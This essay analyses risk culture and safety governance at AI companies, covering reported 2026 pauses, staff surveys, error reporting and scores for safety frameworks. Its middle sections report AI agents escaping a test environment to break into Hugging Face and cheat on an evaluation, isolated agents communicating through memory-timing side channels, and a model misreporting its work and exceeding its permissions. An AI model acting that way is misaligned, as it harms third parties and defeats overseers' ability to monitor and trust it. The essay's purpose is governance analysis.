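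In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. This may have brought assessors closer to the engineers whose work they need to understand, but it would weaken their independence if they now report to managers who have to ship models.

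### Who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

If Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer must both approve a release, the officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only recommend. In October 2024, however, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An executive who runs research cannot be the separate monitor that Measure 8.1 describes, so Anthropic may need to give the monitoring role to someone else if it wants to rely on the presumption.

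Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company can make a model with dangerous capabilities generally available only after internal governance bodies approve its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Group decisions like these make it harder for one executive to force a launch, but also harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

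The Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions, which partly makes up for vague rules on overrides. But they need not keep the records in one place and may wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. An official who wanted to know why a chief executive had overruled an assessor might have to piece the answer together from emails and meeting notes. Meta has not signed the Code and has not promised to keep track of such decisions.

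### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's August pause

Before July 2026, companies had few occasions to use their power to hold back a model when doing so meant a visible sacrifice. IBTimes UK reports that from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

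OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

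On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it cited the break-in alongside the Astra result in its own announcement. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company paused training in response to the break-in and added further restrictions because of Astra. The two causes are hard to separate, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting the pause as foresight.

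The company gave no dollar figure but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Axios reported that OpenAI also gave more computing power to research on how its systems reason. Measure 8.2 covers this kind of resource.

OpenAI did not say who had decided on the August pause. Under its framework, Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The new monitoring rules also give ordinary teams a part in stopping work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers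 were expected to prove, the night before the Challenger launch, that launching was unsafe.

Astra's delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and the company began releasing it two days later, less than four weeks after raising the alarm. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping.

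### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one experiment, agents that should have been isolated exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet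 while hiding from its monitors.

The pause led to a lasting change in how OpenAI trains its most advanced models, which now practise on saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such a step would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He thought that cutting data centres off would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The saved pages may make isolation easier than he expected, but it remains difficult because, as an OpenAI security engineer said in September, thousands of researchers keep building and changing the training environments.

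OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Outsiders had learned of the pause within about a week. They also have to take OpenAI's word for much of the repair work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

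### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

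Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said engineers had to balance two faults. A model that stays strictly within its permissions may give up at the first obstacle, while one that persists may exceed them. She said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The reports do not identify who decided to shelve the release.

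The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had often presented new models. But OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company therefore gave up one of several releases. It also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work.

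OpenAI was still holding the model back on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and the board's committee may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open whether either body has to see a difficult case.

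Keeping a model from customers does not remove all of its risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI employees use some unreleased models for practical work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Pauses at Anthropic and Meta

According to Axios, Anthropic maintained in August that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

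Anthropic went further in October. According to InfoCom, it began to limit its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced that it would train offline. The new limits suggest that the August measures were more than a temporary response to bad publicity, though Anthropic's employees were also pressing for caution that autumn.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. The delay may well have been costly, but a company can attribute almost any late product to safety. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know which test result caused it, the original launch date and who agreed to change that date.

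### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy, so that less careful developers would not set the pace. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This has some merit. If leaders would not have kept the old promise once rivals were close behind, a weaker promise is at least more honest, and employees can plan around it. A company that falls behind also loses influence over how others develop AI and over the laws governments write.

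The change also affects what employees have to prove. Under the old promise, an assessor who wanted a pause had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now executives can agree that they are inadequate and still refuse to pause because a rival is too close. Assessors are trained to judge models, not how far ahead the company is. If several companies stay within a few months of one another, none of them has a significant lead, and each can use the others as its reason for continuing.

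OpenAI's pauses provide some evidence on whether it is futile for one company to stop alone. The company paused for two weeks in August without waiting for an agreement with Anthropic, and still released Astra in early September. Short pauses therefore seem feasible even without a large lead. A six-month pause could be different, and a company might need one that long if it could not find adequate safeguards.

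Before OpenAI uses its own clause about competitors to lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic could usefully adopt the public announcement requirement. If it had to publish each decision not to pause, with its estimate of its lead, outsiders could at least dispute the estimate.

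### Why both companies want common limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that the solution is for everyone to slow down. Amodei and Altman called for this in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that making such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration.

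Whether an agreement between companies would be enough depends on what each gains by breaking it. Suppose each of two companies values a joint pause at 3, both carrying on at 1 and pausing alone at 0. If a company values carrying on alone at 2 and thinks the other will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and carrying on is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so it does better to pause when p is above one half. With these values, the companies mainly need a way to reassure each other, such as outside evaluators who can confirm that both have stopped.

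If a company values carrying on alone at 4, because it could capture most of the market, carrying on is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from pausing. Reassurance that the other will pause then makes no difference, and only a law with penalties would keep both companies to the pause. Executives' statements do not show which case applies, since a leader in either position would call for common limits.

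A company can make its call more convincing by adopting the measures that don't depend on its rivals. OpenAI adopted some of these, safety cases and offline training, before any law required them.

### Telling culture from pressure

Leaders may hold back a model because they take the risk seriously, or because an incident or bad publicity leaves them little choice. An outsider usually sees the same announcement in both cases. The announcement is weaker evidence of a good risk culture if a company with a poor one would probably have done the same.

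Holding back a model is stronger evidence of a good risk culture when the company isn't under outside pressure. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have a strong or a weak risk culture. After a public break-in, perhaps 95% of companies with a strong culture would pause, but so would 80% of those with a weak one, because customers and regulators were watching. A pause would then raise the observer's estimate that the culture is strong from 50% to only 54%. If a test goes badly and nobody outside the company knows, perhaps 60% of companies with a strong culture would hold the model back, compared with 10% of those with a weak one. Learning that the company did so would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. These percentages are made up, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

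By this reasoning, OpenAI's response in July is weak evidence about its culture, because another company had already disclosed the attack and almost any developer would have stopped the work that caused it. The decision to slow Astra is better evidence. OpenAI acted on a doubt before the model had harmed anyone, and it followed a rule it had written earlier. Keeping a rule under pressure is part of a good risk culture, even if the people who wrote it have left. But OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, when ignoring the rule would have been unusually embarrassing.

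The September pause began on the day of the incident, before the public knew about it. The model had gained only limited access and OpenAI had contained it, so a company less worried about risk could have fixed the configuration error and carried on. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also fairly good evidence, because OpenAI based the decision on internal tests, and no outside incident involving the model forced it. But OpenAI made both decisions while employees, regulators and politicians were paying close attention, and just after Altman had endorsed a slower pace.

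Outsiders also hear about a skewed sample of companies' decisions. Companies have good reason to announce restraint and to keep quiet about tests they cut short, so a list of public pauses will make them look more careful than they are. But some restraint stays secret, for instance because a company does not want to reveal a model's abilities to rivals. Counting announcements could therefore overstate or understate how careful companies are.

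Restraint that begins under pressure may still become a habit. To check for this, Zohar and Luria kept measuring for four months after their feedback to supervisors ended. A good time for a similar check at OpenAI would be February 2027, four months after training resumed. It would test whether OpenAI still trains its models offline, and whether the teams that receive an alert still stop work when they cannot explain it within 30 minutes.

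## How can a board or an outsider tell whether the culture is healthy?

A company only occasionally holds back a model, so a board that wants to track its risk culture needs evidence from ordinary months. It can use staff surveys, counts of reports and records of overrides. Outsiders mostly rely on published policies and whatever the company lets inspectors see. Any of these measures can make an unhealthy culture look healthy, and some can do the reverse.

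### What a staff survey can prove

Suppose the company with the June launch asks its 1,000 employees whether they feel able to raise concerns about risk. Of the 600 who reply, 540 say yes. The chief executive can truthfully tell the board that 90% of respondents feel able to speak up, but nobody knows what the other 400 employees think. The share of all employees who feel able to speak up could be anywhere from 54%, if none of those 400 do, to 94%, if all of them do.

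The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) treats it as good practice for at least 70% of a company's staff to agree in a survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The hypothetical company would miss this target if fewer than 160 of the 400 employees who didn't reply felt able to speak up. That could easily happen, because frightened employees have a good reason not to reply, although busy employees do too. If 90% of the replies are positive, at least 78% of staff must reply for the company to be sure that 70% of all its staff agree.

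A survey with a high response rate can still miss a problem. If all 1,000 employees replied and 90% said they felt able to speak up, the other 100 could include all 40 of the company's risk assessors. Employees may also say they feel safe because they are afraid to say otherwise. Politeness is less likely to distort answers about events than answers about feelings, so the company could ask employees whether they noticed a safety problem in the past six months and kept quiet about it, or whether anyone replied to the last concern they raised.

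A survey can use a coin toss to estimate how many employees have kept quiet about a problem without exposing any of them. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. A yes therefore doesn't show that the person kept quiet. If 60% answer yes, about 50 points come from the coins that landed heads. The other 10 come from the half of the staff who answered honestly, so about 20% of employees have kept quiet about a problem. With 600 replies, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 40 assessors it is about 30 points, so the method works for a whole company but not for one team. It also fails if people don't trust it enough to follow the instructions.

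The Future of Life Institute cites no such survey in its entries on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which use evidence up to June 2026. Companies may run surveys and keep the results private. xAI wrote in its safety framework that it may survey employees, but about how they expect AI to develop. If a company did publish a good result, it would be more convincing if the company had promised to publish before it knew the answers, because otherwise it would probably not have published a bad one.

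### Anonymity in small teams

Leaving names off a survey does not make it anonymous. If a team of five replies and the report shows that 0% feel able to speak up, their manager knows what each of them answered.

A manager can also work out people's answers by subtraction. Suppose the company reports that 9 of the 12 people in a department feel able to raise concerns, and that 9 of the 10 people in the department's larger team do. The other two people must both have said no, even though the company never published a result for them.

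Companies can keep survey respondents from being identified by hiding results for any group smaller than ten, along with any other result that would let readers calculate the hidden one. An outside firm should keep the individual answers and summarise written comments, because colleagues can recognise a person's style or pet subject. To make a group large enough to report, the company could combine risk assessors from several teams or combine several rounds of the survey.

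These precautions hide some of what the board most needs to know. Amy Edmondson, who also studied the furniture maker's teams, describes psychological safety in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* as a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. One bad manager can silence a team of six, and a survey that protects those six people's identities will probably also conceal the problem. So the board needs another way to hear from small teams, such as private interviews with someone who does not work for the company's managers.

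### Why better hospital units reported more errors

In the early 1990s Edmondson joined a team of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She compared the error rates of eight units with what staff thought of their nurse manager and their unit. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 study, units whose members rated their manager and colleagues more highly had higher rates of detected errors. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors.

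The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. Edmondson suspected that these units were only more willing to report their errors. She brought in a second researcher to interview staff and watch them work, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses regarded mistakes as normal and were not afraid to tell their manager. In the more punitive units, staff feared being treated like naughty children, according to Harvard Magazine. The detected error rate rose almost linearly with a unit's openness.

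Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. She studied only eight units and did not know how many errors they really made, so she could not show that the open units were safer. But the second researcher's independent observations make her explanation much more convincing than the idea that good managers cause mistakes.

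Other researchers still use reported errors to measure safety. Vogus and Sutcliffe studied 1,033 nurses and 78 managers in 78 hospital units, and measured the benefits of careful teamwork, trust in the manager and standard care plans by the number of medication errors that staff reported. This approach treats fewer reports as a sign of safer care. That may be right in some hospitals, but a board cannot tell from the number alone whether staff made fewer errors or just reported fewer.

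Suppose one AI company has 100 safety problems in a year and its staff report 60. Another has 200 and its staff report 20. Judged by the reports alone, the second looks three times as safe, although it has twice as many problems. A sudden fall in reports at either company could mean that engineers fixed the problems or that a manager punished somebody for mentioning one.

An outsider can estimate what share of problems staff report by looking for problems independently. Suppose staff at an AI company report 30 incidents from its test environments. An outside evaluator searches a sample of the logs and finds 40 incidents, 10 of which staff had reported. This suggests that staff report about one incident in four, and that there were about 120 in all. The true total is probably higher, since staff and the evaluator both tend to notice the most obvious incidents. Even a rough estimate of the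 share that staff report is more useful to the board than a precise count of reports.

Directors should also ask what happened to each report, for instance how long it took to get an answer and whether anything changed. The share of anonymous reports is harder to interpret, because it may rise when staff begin to trust the channel or when they become afraid to sign their names.

When employees report a problem to outsiders, it can show that the company's internal reporting channel is failing. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the matter internally. Award winners are not typical whistleblowers, because their information was good enough to earn a reward, but this also means their companies missed valuable warnings.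 If an employee goes to a regulator, the board should find out whether a manager had already heard the complaint.

### Overrides and the time allowed for assessment

A year in which the chief executive overrode no risk assessors doesn't prove that the culture is healthy. The assessors may have approved everything, or withdrawn their objections under pressure, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch. Suppose a company launches ten models, and its assessors first advise against three. They drop two of those objections before the meeting, and the chief executive overrules the third. The official record would show only one override, even though the first drafts contained three objections. The board should ask for the first drafts as well as the official record, with the reason for every change.

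Override counts are also too small to prove much. A company that launches six models in a year has about a 5% chance of recording no overrides even if its leaders override assessors on 39% of launches. One recorded override with a full explanation may be a better sign than none, because it at least shows that an assessor objected and nobody hid the objection.

The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the power to override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. This would make the group stronger, but directors would no longer have overrides to count and would have to look for pressure on the group's members instead. They could start with how members are appointed, since OpenAI's leaders currently choose them.

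The time set aside for assessment is also a weak measure, because engineers may keep changing the model during those weeks. The board should compare how many days the company planned for assessment with how many days assessors had a finished model, and check which tests they dropped. Automated tests may take less time, so fewer days are not always a bad sign.

It also matters whether the assessment has to be finished before internal use or only before public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators completed their tests only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. Those tests might protect customers well, but they would come too late to prevent harm from internal use, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment.

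### Scores for published safety frameworks

Outsiders rarely see drafts or test schedules, so they often judge companies by their published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company's framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

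Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest for governance, which includes culture. The median there was 20%, but a company could have scored 75% by copying others. This suggests that companies already know how to write better governance rules and have chosen not to.

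The results on culture and risk officers look like this:

| Criterion | Higher scores | What earned them | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% | Statements that take severe risks seriously and commit to reducing them | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% |
| Risk culture | NVIDIA, 75% | Safety drills, and interviews with engineers about early warning signs | Eight of the twelve, 10% or less |
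| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Anonymous reporting, with a promise from Anthropic to protect staff from retaliation | OpenAI, 25% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | The responsible scaling officer | Eight of the twelve, 0% |

These scores measure what a company's framework describes, not its culture. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than it has published, or may break its promises, and that they did not assess whether the practices described were any good. They also read only the frameworks, so OpenAI's low score for speaking up does not count its separate Raising Concerns Policy.

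xAI shows how misleading the scores can be. It earned 50% for tone from the top partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. Yet Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A chief executive who wanted a better score for tone could get one by adding a paragraph.

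SaferAI also helped write the framework of one of the companies it scored, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

Several scores are now out of date:

- Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and so predates the rewrite of February 2026.
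- OpenAI's score does not cover its newer Frontier Governance Framework.
- Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 about an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, whereas SaferAI had scored its earlier Frontier AI Framework.

xAI and Google DeepMind had already revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI lost points because the new version replaced "would" with "may" in many places. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fuller frameworks but had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. A longer document can therefore score higher on many criteria while promising less on the decision that matters most. The institute's panel used SaferAI's list of topics and some of its evidence, so its grades for frameworks are not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's results.

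### Grades for whistleblowing policies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. By the 2026 edition, Anthropic had also published its policy, but the other seven of the nine companies had not. The institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether they can appeal, based on international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive.

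Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The gaps between the first three are too small to mean much, and their ranking depends on what a reader cares about. Anthropic scored 10 on protecting reports about AI safety but only 3 on how it investigates reports, while OpenAI scored 6 on both. Google's score came mostly from its answers to the institute's questionnaire, which outsiders cannot check against a published policy.

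All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for instance by tracking the speed of investigations, the number of appeals and the satisfaction of people who report. The zeros may partly reflect secrecy, because the institute gave zero wherever it found no information. Large companies in other industries do publish such figures. The institute says many large companies release yearly statistics, and it names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as open about their reporting systems.

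The institute's reviewers also compared policies with conduct and found mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

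Counting complaints is no more reliable than counting errors. The Future of Life Institute's list of cases against Google includes a senior sales employee who alleged retaliation, but a London tribunal dismissed all her claims. The institute found no reported whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers gave these companies a little credit for this, while others thought there was nothing to judge. Given Edmondson's study, the second view seems right, because a company with no known complaints may have contented staff, frightened staff or little press coverage.

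The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on what it can document. Its evidence also dates from before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

### How bank supervisors inspect culture

Bank supervisors have more experience of checking whether such documents match practice. In April 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, issued guidance on assessing risk culture using four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. Measure 8.3 covers mostly the same topics. Under the guidance, supervisors should combine what they learn from their ordinary work, such as meetings with directors and reviews of the bank's decisions, rather than use the indicators as a checklist. They should raise worrying patterns with the board before those patterns cause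 losses.

Australia's inquiry into Commonwealth Bank went much deeper. In August 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency took the bank to court, alleging that it had failed to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, then appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. The panel read internal documents, interviewed directors and staff, and traced how the bank had handled particular problems.

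The panel reported in May 2018 that years of financial success had made people at the bank less alert, especially to risks such as misconduct and weak compliance. Staff were so collegial that they challenged one another too little, and executives seldom lost much pay when they managed risk badly. The bank's own auditors had repeatedly criticised its controls against money laundering, but directors had not pressed managers hard enough to fix them. The regulator made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had dealt with the findings.

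A survey might have recorded the friendly atmosphere as a strength. The panel could see the harm it did by tracing warnings from the people who raised them to the people who ignored them. But the panel knew from the start that something had gone wrong. Investigators who know the outcome can find complacency in almost any company, and they might have praised the same teamwork at a bank with no scandal.

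An AI company could reduce this bias by having an outsider trace decisions chosen at random, including launches that caused no trouble. For each one, the outsider would compare the first test results and draft recommendations with what the chief executive read, and interview the people at each level separately. Three decisions a year would be too few for statistical conclusions, but they would show the board whether bad news had reached the chief executive intact. The Boeing panel similarly learned what staff misunderstood by interviewing them as well as reading the company's documents.

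The Australian panel needed about eight months, which would be too slow for an AI company. An inspector who arrives after an incident will also find that teams have changed and that people remember events differently.

### Evaluators inside AI companies and audits in Illinois

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators present all year could avoid the Australian panel's delay and hindsight. They could read a disputed test result on the day it arrived, notice who stopped speaking in a meeting, and search the logs for unreported incidents. METR and Redwood Research have already found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a short pilot review.

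Whether outside evaluators could inspect culture depends on what the companies let them do. A specialist who is only allowed to test the model will learn little about why an assessor dropped an objection. To do the work of the Australian panel, evaluators would need to attend launch meetings, see early drafts and talk to staff without a manager present. Staff would need to know that they are allowed to have these conversations. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Whatever the company's real reasons were, his former colleagues may therefore be cautious with the next evaluators.

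Evaluators must also be free to publish bad news. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies zero on this, because none had promised in its framework to let outsiders write their reports without interference. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have offered to pay outside testers. Payment is reasonable for skilled work, but an evaluator who depends on the company for future contracts may soften its report. It would be better for several companies to pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators. Evaluators should also rotate, because those who spend years alongside the same colleagues may come to share their assumptions.

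Even independent evaluators would lack the powers of a bank supervisor such as the Australian regulator, which could demand documents and make the bank hold more capital. A company can usually ask evaluators it has invited to leave. The European AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor, and could use its powers to trace how a company reached a launch decision.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's panel sees this as a real means of holding companies to account, but warns that audits could become box-ticking exercises. How much an audit reveals about culture will depend on what the auditor has to check. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer can confirm that executives answered an assessor's objection within the deadline,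 but not that the answer made sense or that the assessor had felt free to object more strongly.

If auditors compare a company's conduct only with its own framework, they may reward vague promises. A company that promises "appropriate" time for assessment and allows two weeks may pass, even though one that promises ten weeks and allows nine has broken its rule. This would give leaders who want an easy audit a reason to weaken the framework. Auditors could counter this by reporting which promises were too vague to check and by privately interviewing a sample of assessors about what happened before the official record began.
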